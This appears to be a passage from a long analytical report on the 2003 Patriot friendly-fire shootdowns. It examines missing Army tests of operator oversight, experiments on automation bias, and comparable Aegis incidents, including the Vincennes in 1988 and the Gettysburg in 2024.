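Even a perfect result would therefore have ruled out only error rates above about 10 percent, with 95 percent confidence. To rule out a rate of one in 4,556, at which half of the wartime alarms would have been false, the Army would have needed about 13,600 friendly flights without an error. Three batteries watched the test, but they all observed the same few flights. No live test could have been large enough, so the Army would have had to count errors during exercises and everyday operations near busy airfields.

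The testers also planned to count cases of interference from other military transmitters. Such interference later became a leading explanation for the false track in the F/A-18 shootdown, but the testers were mainly checking whether it disrupted voice and data links. In any case, three batteries could not have reproduced the conditions of 2003, when the Coalition deployed about 60.

The Army had put off checking for erroneous engagements until the initial operational test of the complete PAC-3 system, which was supposed to come before full production. *Patriot PAC-3 Missile System*, an entry in the 1998 annual report of the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), gave late 1999 as the date for full production. The program slipped, and the Army was still running operational tests in 2002. According to FlightGlobal, five of the six PAC-3 missiles fired in those tests worked, but problems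 hindered all four of the firings that combined them with older Patriot missiles. The faults included a failed launch generator and a glitch in test software, which concern whether a missile will launch when the crew wants it to. The Army postponed its production decision.

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, issued its report on the PAC-3 tests in October 2002, five months before the war. If the Army had kept to its 1996 plan, those tests measured the rate of erroneous engagements, and the Pentagon had the result. The Army's confidence in the system would be much harder to defend if that rate was high than if it was low. DOT&E listed the Secretary of Defense, the service secretaries and Congress among those it kept informed that year, but it did not list any Patriot units.

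### Warnings about identification

The weakness of aircraft identification had been public knowledge for two decades. In February 1982, GAO, which audits government programs for Congress, found that the US ability to identify aircraft was limited. Its report, *Critical Considerations in Developing Improved Capability To Identify Aircraft*, presented this largely as a limit on firepower. Pilots often had to fly close enough to see a target before firing, so they could not use long-range missiles to their full potential. Better identification would let commanders relax that requirement.

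GAO's *Combat Identification Systems* (1995) recommended that the Secretary of Defense create a single funding line for two programs meant to reduce friendly fire, the Army's battlefield identification program and the Navy's aircraft identification program, but the Pentagon did not do so. In June 2001, 21 months before the war, GAO's *Combat Identification Systems* (2001) told the Secretary of Defense that without stronger efforts the Pentagon "may well continue to contend with problems leading to friendly fire incidents". That prediction proved correct, but it was about equipment and management across the armed forces and gave a Patriot officer no particular reason to doubt a missile symbol.

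The evidence about Mode 4 is less precise. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had written about its reliability by the mid-1990s. In January 2005, the Defense Science Board said it had performed badly in "many training exercises." The board's task force named no exercise and gave no failure rate, though it had heard from the Joint Combat Identification Evaluation Team, which assessed how well the services told friend from foe.

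This is the warning most likely to have reached soldiers, since units that took part in the exercises would have seen the failures for themselves. But it did not necessarily make them distrust a missile label. A crew that knew friendly aircraft often failed to answer might hesitate to shoot at an unidentified aircraft, yet not doubt that an object the computer had labelled a missile was one. To doubt the label for the same reason, they needed to know that the computer used the missing reply in choosing it.

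The evidence from the 1991 Gulf War is weaker still. The stories of near misses with friendly aircraft come from Hawley's later recollections. In his 2004 course slides, Bertuccelli dated "ghosting" (false targets on the operators' screens) to 1991 and wrote that the simulators did not train crews for it, but he cited no specific source for either point. The Army wrote its requirement on "spurious targets" in 1992 and revised it in 1993, which offers some support, but the phrase could also refer to debris from Iraqi Scuds, which often broke up in flight. The soldiers Riggs traveled with had never seen ghost missiles before they reached Kuwait, so if the Army learned about them in 1991, it had not passed this on to their unit.

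### Warnings that people supervise automation poorly

Hawley later said he had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper. The paper is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell how specific his warning was or who read it.

Hawley's next warning is public. He wrote *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command* (1994) as a contractor for the Army Research Institute, which studied soldiers' behavior and training. He described the operator's job in systems such as Patriot as "monitoring a computer controller and intervening in the case of abnormal situations". He expected operators to lose track of what was happening, so that they would notice an abnormal situation late and take too long to decide what to do. He also expected them to lose, over the years, the skills they needed to take over. Both problems would be most obvious in critical moments and when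 the pace of operations was high.

In 1994 Hawley also warned that operators could easily forget which mode an automated system was in. He was discussing proposed systems that would let operators change the level of automation during a battle, and he did not connect the danger with Patriot's launcher settings. He later concluded that the tactical director might have forgotten the system's mode on 2 April 2003.

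Hawley's sharpest criticism, made nine years before the war, was of semi-automatic mode, where he described something close to operators ratifying the computer's decisions. Patriot's designers had kept operators involved by making them type entries and press switches in response to those decisions. Hawley compared this to an older practice of making operators write in a logbook, which they could do without thinking about what they wrote. It left decision makers with the impression that people had a meaningful role, but he thought real control required more than "perfunctory participation".

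Hawley did not predict the shootdowns. He did not discuss fratricide, false tracks or aircraft that the computer mistakes for missiles, and he did not estimate how often operators would miss an error. He also had no experimental results. His team was building a simulator on a personal computer to study these questions, but the contract ended for lack of money before they finished it.

The simulator would have included an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, which could normally run everything unless operators chose to take over some of the work. Hawley did not simply want to give people more control, and he even asked how much the Army was willing to pay for skilled operators at lower levels when it could leave the harder decisions to experts at higher command posts. An official could have read the paper as an argument for more automation with better support for its users.

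Few officials are likely to have read the paper. The Army released it in June 1994 but sent it only to the Defense Department's technical archive, where anyone who knew of it could request a copy. Nothing suggests that it reached Patriot crews or their commanders.

The Army Research Institute returned to the subject in about 2001, when it was considering combat robots. In *Human Sergeants, Robot Soldiers*, Barnett and Holmquist drew on two decades of experience with automation in aircraft. They warned that people check a machine less as it becomes more reliable, and so become less likely to notice when it fails. They also described mode errors, such as a pilot raising the landing gear while the plane is still on the runway. They recommended testing soldiers with simulated equipment before the Army built anything. Their advice was about future weapons, but Patriot crews were already doing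 the kind of work they described.

Hawley quotes a 2001 report in which the Defense Science Board warned of a growing risk that training failures would cancel out the promise of new equipment. The board was writing about the armed forces in general, and Hawley cites no passage from the report about Patriot.

### The test that was missing

None of these warnings showed whether the crew in the van would notice, before firing, that the computer had put a missile symbol on a friendly aircraft.

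| Date | Warning | Who had it | Known to have reached Patriot crews? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | Patriot misclassified tracks in tests | Army testers and developers | No |
| 1982 to 2001 | The Pentagon could not identify aircraft well enough, or was managing the problem badly | Congress, the Secretary of Defense and the public | No |
| Before 2003 | Mode 4 failed in exercises | The Pentagon and the units that took part | Probably, through experience |
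| 1992 | Hawley objected to automatic mode | The Army, by Hawley's account | No |
| 1994 | Operators would notice problems late and lose their skills | The Army Research Institute and a technical archive | No |
| About 2001 | People stop checking machines that seem reliable | The Army Research Institute | No |

Hawley's 2007 review of human-factors work on Patriot is the best evidence that nobody had tested the assumption that operators could compensate for the computer's classification errors. An Army officer responsible for the system had asked how 20 years of such work had missed the problems that the shootdowns exposed. Hawley's team went through the available assessments and test reports from the mid-1980s on and found no such test.

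Some of the earlier results had shown signs of trouble. According to Hawley, officials usually dismissed them as isolated training issues that the Army's schools or the units could fix later, and most "were never actually addressed". The assessments did not cover whether operators could still supervise the system effectively. They also omitted well-known accidents involving similar work, such as the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the US Navy's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988.

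Calling a problem a training issue may have made it easier to ignore. If testers found a fault in the equipment, the program's manager had to produce a plan to fix it before the Army would release the system. The Army's independent evaluator could not require a similar plan from the commands responsible for training. Hawley bases this account on a 2006 test, so the arrangement may have been different in the 1990s.

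The 1996 plan supports his account of how the Army judged human performance. Ash and colleagues asked whether soldiers could do their jobs to the required standard with the training they had received, but listed this as an "additional" issue, below the "critical" ones. The Army would consider the issue settled if the upgrade did not make the equipment worse by the standards for ergonomics, ease of use, health and safety. Surveys and questionnaires would supply much of the evidence on ease of use. The soldiers' performance of their tasks could "help support" the verdict but would not determine it.

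Questionnaires are a poor way to find this weakness. Hawley writes that operators often "don't know what they don't know". An operator who believes that the computer never confuses aircraft with missiles has no reason to report difficulty spotting such mistakes.

The testers could have collected much better evidence. They planned to put five video cameras in a battery's van and record the operators' switch actions. Nine crews would each fight a simulated air battle at least twice on real Patriot consoles. But the plan includes no measure of how often a crew rejected a wrong label.

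Such a measure would have needed far fewer trials than a search for rare computer errors, because the testers could have put the error into the simulation themselves. If all nine crews had fired at a mislabeled friendly aircraft, the Army could have concluded with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 28 percent of similar crews would catch the mistake. Even that rough figure would have cast serious doubt on the assumption that operators would make up for the computer's errors.

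If nine crews had missed the error, Patriot's developers could still have blamed the crews' training. Hawley and a colleague had reviewed a sample of Army operational tests in 1990 and found that poor soldier preparation was among the most common reasons tests failed. The Army might have filed the result with the other training issues, but it would have had a record that crews trained this way fired at friendly aircraft.

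Hawley writes that he cannot be certain the specialists overlooked the problems completely, only that no discussion of them got into the documents. Individual testers or officers may have had doubts that they never wrote down. Hawley also thinks the Army divided human-factors work into separate fields, such as training and equipment design, so that problems involving both "fell through the cracks".

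The Army came closest to describing the crews' weakness only after the invasion, in the briefing on lost skills that Government Executive reported in July 2003. By the Army's account, the decline had begun in about 1991, so the Army could have looked for the problem at any time in the 12 years before the war.

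## Experiments on people who approve a machine's recommendation

For years before the war, psychologists had been testing in simulated cockpits whether people would reject a machine's wrong instructions. People with an automated aid followed more than half of its wrong instructions, even with the correct information on the same screen. In recent experiments on identifying aircraft, people followed wrong advice much less often, but they also rejected good advice. Those participants gave their own answer before they received the machine's, whereas a Patriot crew saw the computer's label first. No public record shows the Army measuring how often a Patriot crew would reject a wrong label.

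### Wrong instructions in a simulated cockpit

In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center and Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago studied people who relied on an automated cue instead of looking for information themselves. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits for two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid fails to report it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. The Tornado shootdown resembles a commission error, since the crew acted on a wrong label from the computer.

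*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five studies, describes a more tightly controlled test with 80 students. Each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. They had 10 seconds to respond to a gauge before it returned to normal. Half the students also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were.

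The aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly, failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65 percent. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

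On average, these students thought the aid was about 82 percent reliable, when it was actually 94 percent reliable both in announcing events and in giving instructions. Expecting the aid to make mistakes often therefore did not ensure that they caught each one. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

The aid still improved the average score, from 83.68 correct responses without it to 88.67 with it. That is almost exactly the aid's own score of 88, which might suggest that the students added nothing. But they responded correctly to 83.03 of the events that the aid got right and 5.64 of the 12 that it got wrong:

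83.03 + 5.64 = 88.67

Participants corrected nearly half of the aid's errors but lost almost as many points through their own mistakes. A crew that approved everything, as in Hawley's "de facto fully automated system", would have corrected none of them.

A Patriot van has two operators, so one might catch what the other misses. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 of them working alone and the rest in pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped watch the displays and worked through multiplication problems. The pairs made no fewer errors of either kind than students working alone. Across the whole experiment, participants followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, or 54 percent. In a parallel NASA simulation, two-person crews of trained pilots also showed automation bias.

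The same experiment tested some simple remedies. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen made no difference, and telling students beforehand that they must verify every instruction did not reliably help. Students who were taught how people come to rely too much on automated aids followed fewer wrong instructions, an average of 2.59 compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But they still followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions, and the explanation did not reduce missed events.

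This is a reason not to rely on the "second look" that commanders wanted after the loss of the Tornado, because nothing in the standby arrangement made anyone check a track before raising the launchers.

### Advice on whether an aircraft is friendly

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to that of the Patriot operators. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to use the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

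Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. With an AI adviser, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. People who had failed every practice round changed their answer after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect practice scores.

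A changed answer is not necessarily a mistake, because the advice may have been right. On average, participants had identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so many would have been wise to listen to a good adviser.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets changed to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the civilians 9 percent. The AI was right in about half of the rounds, so the rates for wrong advice alone are roughly twice as high. The researchers' statistical model estimated them at 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

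| Participants | How often the aid was right | Time limit | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in a simulated cockpit, alone | 88% of events | 10 seconds for a gauge | 65% |
| Students in a simulated cockpit, alone or in pairs | Described as highly reliable | 10 seconds for a gauge | 54% |
| Civilians identifying aircraft | About 50% | 7 or 10 seconds for the first answer | 18% |
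| West Point cadets identifying aircraft | About 50% | 7 or 10 seconds for the first answer | 8% |

The cadets' result is the best evidence here against assuming that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes. It may reflect their military training, but Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have proved it. The civilians came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets also scored better during practice, 77 percent against 52 percent, although the statistical model adjusted for that.

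The cockpit and aircraft-identification experiments probably differed in their results largely because of when people received the advice. In the identification experiments, people who had already called an aircraft friendly had to abandon that answer to follow bad advice. Students in the cockpit heard the instruction while steering and watching several displays, and could follow it without having formed an opinion. The Patriot crews' situation was more like the students'. Their consoles showed tracks that the computer had already classified, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the crews had to identify the tracks themselves first.

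### When people reject good advice

People can also err by trusting a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues reported that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 percent. These figures appear to be inflated, because they are based on 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the civilians, about as many as the design would produce if every easier round with AI advice were included. If so, a participant who was right, got matching advice from the AI and kept the same answer would count as having rejected good advice.

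Even after a rough correction, the cadets still rejected a good deal of the AI's advice. About 258 of their 516 rounds should have had correct advice, and they kept their first answer in 229 of those and changed it in about 29. If their first answers were as accurate as in practice, about 59 of the 258 were wrong, so the cadets would have accepted only about half of the AI's useful corrections. They may have distrusted the AI or felt sure of themselves, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two.

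Patriot crews also rejected the computer's labels, as Echo Battery's crew did the day after Lieutenant White's death. They were probably right, but a crew that no longer believes its screen may also ignore a real missile. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) note in introducing an experiment on drone collisions, in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, that an aid's false alarms and its misses affect users differently. Researchers have not settled whether this is because one kind of error is more noticeable or because the two affect trust differently. Echo's crew had experienced both a stream of false tracks and a fatal mistake, so their case cannot show which explanation is right.

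### Three ways to approve a wrong label

Someone who approves a wrong recommendation may not have looked for evidence against it, may have seen the evidence but given it too little weight, or may have stopped expecting a usually reliable machine to fail. The remedy depends on which of these happened. Better displays or more time may help a person who did not look, but they won't help much if that person would dismiss the evidence anyway.

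Skitka tried to separate the first two explanations by giving people both readings, so that they didn't need to look for them. She asked 70 students to imagine being pilots who hear a bang and smell smoke. The computer reports that engine 1 is on fire, while the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. Each student chose between the engines 18 times, with changes in the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and in whether an airport was near or far away. The students usually believed the more reliable source, and they showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. Another 69 students showed no overall preference for the computer in a similar test about a car.

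She concluded that people in the simulator had followed wrong instructions because they failed to check, since people shown both sources did not favor the computer. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because the students in these scenarios had no steering to do and knew exactly how reliable each source was. A person with a few seconds and no such figures might see a gauge and still dismiss it. There were also differences between people that the averages did not show. In the engine test, some students leaned toward the computer and others toward the gauges, so two crews with the same training might handle the same conflict differently.

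The crews that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 may have failed to check the track's flight data, but the record does not establish this. No published account shows the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado opening that data, and on 2 April the accidental launch cut short any check Echo's crew might have made. Alpha Battery's officers did check and held fire, which suggests that checking could make a difference, but not that the other crews neglected a chance to check.

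There is less evidence that crews saw a contradiction and discounted it. Other friendly aircraft may have been on the screens in both engagements, but to show that a crew discounted them, investigators would need testimony that an operator noticed one, understood that it cast doubt on the missile symbol, and trusted the symbol anyway. Most of the evidence the crews are known to have considered, such as the missing IFF reply and the second battery's report, wrongly suggested that the target was hostile.

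The third explanation depends on how often the machine fails. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Hawley and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people performed better when a task could pass back and forth between person and machine than when the division of work was fixed. Patriot crews could already change modes, but the order that launched the missiles on 2 April shows that this flexibility can also be dangerous.

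Patriot fits this explanation only in part, because its false missile tracks were common and many crews had reason by then to expect them. Convincing false tracks, like the one Echo fired at, may have been rare. The public accounts do not record how many false anti-radiation missile labels the crew that shot down the Tornado had seen.

In both engagements the operators noticed when the computer reported a missile, but had difficulty judging whether the report was right. The shootdowns therefore don't look like ordinary lapses of attention either, although General Vane complained of a "lack of vigilance". Hawley's team cited a half-hour limit on close watching, but that limit applies to displays on which little is happening. None of the three explanations covers the apparent mode error behind the launch on 2 April.

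The experiments suggest that telling operators how reliable the machine is might have helped in all three cases. In the engine test, students used this information sensibly. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, but in only 4.6 percent when it was still being tested. Patriot crews could have used error rates for each label in the same way, but someone would have had to measure them first.

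### Fear, orders and long waits

None of these participants was in danger. The students received course credit, and the cadets could earn bonus points worth 0.1 percent of their course total. In the engine test, Skitka varied the imagined risk by changing the distance to the nearest airport, but this did not affect the students' choices. Real fear might make people check more carefully, because a mistake would kill someone, or it might make them fire sooner. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed they could die if they held fire, and they could not see the people in the jet. An experimenter cannot ethically reproduce that belief, so it remains uncertain which effect it would have.

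The participants also had no commander. Even in the two-person crews, nobody with authority told students that the aid was right, and students could reject its instruction without disobeying an order. Alpha's officers had to delay carrying out an order while they checked, so their restraint is more impressive than a cadet's refusal to change a survey answer.

Formal procedures also complicate the comparison. Kahn and colleagues point out that if senior commanders set procedures that require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors are caused by the commanders' decision, not by an individual's automation bias. An experiment could measure how much of the error comes from such a rule by giving one group a rule like Patriot's self-defense rule and comparing it with a group that has no such rule, but none of these experiments did so.

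The longest test covered about 67 minutes of simulated flight, with an event every 40 seconds on average and an error by the aid about every six minutes. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes. Patriot crews could wait days or weeks for a real missile. Researchers would need very long sessions to recreate that, and even then each participant might see only one or two wrong labels. If people check less as a machine's failures become rarer, the cockpit results may understate how often a crew would accept an unexpected error. But the false tracks in Iraq gave crews regular practice at doubting the screen, which would make them less likely to accept one.

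## Evidence from later Patriot tests and other air defense systems

After the two shootdowns, the US military gave people more control over when a Patriot battery could fire. The Navy's Aegis system already left more of the work to its crews. Both systems offer evidence on whether more human control prevents such mistakes, and much of it is discouraging. In a 2006 Army test, Patriot crews using corrected software still engaged friendly aircraft. In 2024 the captain of an Aegis cruiser decided to fire at two Navy F/A-18s and destroyed one.

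### What the military changed after April 2003

Hawley recounted in 2017 that after the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defense. A battery could shoot only when the Air Force's controlling authority specifically allowed it. Under this rule, the crew in Kuwait could not have fired at the Tornado without asking someone who might have known that two jets were returning. Hawley gives no date for the order. According to Riggs, Echo Battery still had permission to fire on its own the day after it shot down Lieutenant White, so the ban may have come later or reached the batteries slowly.

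Hawley thought the ban effectively "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission. Patriot units fired no more missiles in that campaign, and they had no more Iraqi ballistic missiles to engage. The absence of further shootdowns therefore shows little about whether the new arrangement led to better decisions.

The earlier example of when to fire can help estimate whether asking permission is worth the delay. Suppose that the ballistic missile label is right nine times in ten, that an intercept saves 20 lives and that a mistaken shot kills two people. If the Air Force caught every false alarm, asking permission would save 0.2 lives per alarm (0.1 × 2). If the delay prevented a share r of the intercepts, 18r lives would be lost per alarm (0.9 × 20 × r). Asking is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents less than about 1.1 percent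 of intercepts. For the anti-radiation label, which the example took to be right one time in ten, asking would save up to 1.8 lives per alarm and lose at most 0.4. On these numbers, the Air Force had good reason to require permission for shots at supposed anti-radiation missiles, but much less reason to require it for supposed ballistic missiles, unless false alarms were far more common than the wartime firings suggest.

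Other changes lasted longer. The Army accepted that the system is not always right, which Hawley thought was the most important change. The Army also added oversight to the chain of people who approve a shot and put events like those of 2003 into training. Instructors taught operators how to query the system to confirm or refute a label. But the Army did not make the training much longer, and operators still moved on to other jobs before they became really proficient.

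In January 2017 the Air Force still held the authority for every Patriot shot, according to Hawley. The services may have changed the arrangement since.

### The test of the new software

The Army's main technical response was a software package, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), meant to correct many of the faults the war had exposed. The Army tested it together with a new team in the battalion command post, the Fire Coordination Center. The center resembled the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser, where a larger group builds a picture of the sky. If the center worked, it would take over the decision to fire from the existing pairing of battery van and command post. Hawley, whose team evaluated the soldiers' performance in the test, wrote in 2007 that the Army was implicitly admitting that "two people inside a van" could no longer do the job.

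The center had to give its staff a better picture than the crews had in 2003, and do so fast enough. That speed was hard to achieve if, as Hawley believed, the crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds.

The test unit trained from the fall of 2005 to the summer of 2006 and completed its scheduled training events, but individuals and crews did not reach the performance goals. Hawley's team saw instructors concentrating on getting through the events. The team also saw too little practice in fighting air battles, low standards and poor feedback afterward. It had described many of these weaknesses in its reports on Patriot training.

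Hawley writes that fratricides like those of 2003 were "all-too-frequent" during the test, as were the conditions that lead to them, such as lost tracks, tracks the system matched wrongly and broken network links. Hawley does not say how many friendly aircraft the crews engaged, or out of how many, so nobody can compare the result with the war.

When a poorly trained crew fails, evaluators also cannot tell whether the software, the new command arrangement or the soldiers' lack of skill was responsible. Hawley thought this test risked being what GAO calls a "hollow test", one that takes place on schedule but teaches the Army little. Planners restricted or scripted many events to work around the soldiers' weak skills. This probably made the crews look better than they were, since Hawley later wrote that mistakes of this kind are most common when a test departs from its script.

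For the same reason, the test was not a fair trial of the Fire Coordination Center. It did show that adding people and better software was not enough when the operators had not learned to use them. According to Hawley, the Army Evaluation Center similarly concluded that PDB-6 required more of its operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for.

Hawley reports "enormous pressure" on his team to support a conditional release, in which the Army fields a system on the promise of fixing its problems later. He writes that the request for that release mostly ignored the human errors and training problems in the test results. A program manager could have answered that the new software corrected known faults and that withholding it would leave crews with the old version. That argument has some force, but the promise of later fixes was weak because the Army's evaluator could not make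 the training commands produce a plan. Hawley is the only public source for this dispute. He was a participant with his own recommendations to defend, and he does not say whether the Army approved the release.

Hawley and colleagues had some success testing new training methods with the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, the unit whose Echo Battery had shot down White. Hawley called the trial a tentative first step. Ten years later, he wrote that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of Patriot software, particularly when operators faced situations they had not seen in training.

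### Patriot and Aegis

Aegis is the radar, computer and missile system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares it with Patriot. Both systems can identify tracks automatically, pick out targets for an operator to engage, or fire unless somebody stops them.

The Army and the Navy used these similar systems differently. In 2002 the Army told Patriot crews that automatic engagement was the default. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and enlisted sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned them that the IFF equipment might not be working. CSET concludes that the Army organized itself to favor the system's decisions and the Navy to favor people's, and that both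 approaches have led to disaster.

The comparison makes a fair point about organizations, but its evidence is thin. Its evidence about the Navy comes largely from that manual and one accident in 1988, and CSET does not compare how often the two systems fired at the wrong target. The manual is also less skeptical than it first appears. It told sailors who were short of time and had no correct IFF reply to "assume that the contact is an enemy". The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado reasoned in much the same way.

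CSET also states that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. This presumably refers to the Tornado, since Hawley writes that the batteries in the F/A-18 case were in automatic mode. It supports the view that someone in the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado pressed the engage button.

A 1988 Navy accident is the usual example of people overruling a machine that was right. On 3 July, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter diving toward the ship, although according to CSET, Aegis had correctly identified it as a civilian aircraft that was climbing.

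In *Meaning-less Human Control*, the political scientists Bode and Watts (2021) agree that the Aegis display showed the airliner climbing. But they cite the Pentagon's inquiry, which contradicts the other half of that account. It found that Aegis could not determine what type of aircraft it was tracking and left that to human judgment.

The false report of a dive may have begun with the computer. Aegis first gave the airliner track number 4474, then automatically changed it to 4131, the number that another ship, the USS Sides, was using. It reassigned 4474 to a Navy attack jet landing on a carrier. The captain of the Vincennes did not know about the change. Anyone who then asked for the altitude of track 4474 would have received the altitude of the descending jet. If this is what happened, some of the crew were looking at accurate data about the wrong aircraft, rather than simply disregarding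 a correct display.

The captain of the Sides, a frigate without Aegis, received the same radar data over a link and held fire because the aircraft "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft". Alpha Battery also held fire in 2003. In both cases, a crew with information similar to that of the crew that fired made the right choice, but under less pressure. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, the airliner seemed to be heading straight for it, and its captain decided to fire within four minutes of the airliner appearing on radar.

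### Whether automation makes human control meaningless

Bode and Watts cataloged 28 air defense systems and examined four cases in which such systems shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They argue that automation has made human control "meaningless" in some situations because the systems are too fast and complex for operators to think a decision through. Like Hawley, they think that operators gradually lost their active role, and they call the role that remains "minimal but impossibly complex".

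Bode and Watts point to a US law from 1987 under which ballistic missile defenses may not fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". No one has defined what counts as such a decision, so the military can satisfy the law by giving an operator a veto and a few seconds to use it. Bode and Watts fear that governments have come to accept this arrangement as normal, and they want a treaty that sets a higher standard.

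Bode and Watts propose a standard with three conditions. Operators must understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's choice instead of trusting it too much. Operators should also be able to abort an attack. These conditions come close to the information, skill and authority that a substantive decision requires, though Bode and Watts treat lack of time as a separate problem. The crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire but did not fully meet any of the three conditions.

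The weakest part of the argument is the choice of cases. All four ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often operators of the same systems caught a mistake, as Alpha's officers did in 2003. Limiting the claim to "some situations" makes it easier to defend but leaves open how common those situations are.

Two of the cases also provide little evidence about automation. In 2014 the crew of a Buk missile launcher shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. The launcher was apparently working alone, and experts told reporters that its crew would have seen little more than a target at 33,000 feet. In January 2020 an Iranian Tor-M1 unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after takeoff. An Iranian commander said that the operator had received warnings of cruise missiles, could not reach his superiors and had about ten seconds to decide.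 Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual rather than automatic mode, but are not sure. Like the Patriot crew in Kuwait, both crews lacked outside information, but they might have fired even with much less automated equipment.

The Patriot case supports the argument best. However, Bode and Watts rely heavily on Hawley for that case, so their agreement with him adds little independent evidence.

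### The USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two airmen in the first jet ejected just before the missile hit it, and both survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), an account of the investigation that the Navy released in December 2025.

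The circumstances were much like those of 2003. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had fired drones and cruise missiles at the carrier's strike group that night. People on the Gettysburg mistook the first jet for another cruise missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

Two systems should have shown that the jets were friendly. Link 16, the network over which ships and aircraft share their positions, had worked badly for weeks and had failed for about three hours that evening. IFF had several intermittent faults. Sometimes it did not display replies in Mode 5, the newer encrypted mode, and sometimes it showed old ones. The operators on duty did not know that IFF was not working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the Navy radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar.

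People made many mistakes as well. Observers on the Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, and the ship's track display labeled the two jets "unknown". The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, and its crew had taken no part in planning the day's attack on Yemen. Its captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised to learn that commanders had reassigned some of the attacking jets to defend against drones. A battle watch captain did not give an order to stop until almost five minutes after the first report of the shooting. By then it was too late for the first two jets, because the crew had fired both missiles within about a minute, but the third could still have been in danger.

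The investigators put most of the blame on the captain. They found that his decision was wrong given "the totality of information available" to him, that he had lost his grasp of the situation, and that his team could not help him regain it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they also criticized the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The Navy relieved Hodges of command in January 2025.

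On this evidence a person decided to fire, and none of the accounts describes an automatic launch. But faulty equipment hid much of the information that could have corrected the mistake. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and affected ships across the fleet. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults and started 15 training initiatives. Its public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning crew members did not press their doubts on their superiors. It does not mention the equipment faults.

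The captain's choice was neither clearly a ratification nor clearly a substantive decision. He had the authority to hold fire and, in the investigators' view, enough information to see that he should, but he did not hold fire. The press accounts leave out whether the computer or a sailor first labeled the jet a cruise missile, and the Navy redacted much of the report. If the computer applied the label and the team accepted it without checking, the case would look more like the Tornado shootdown.

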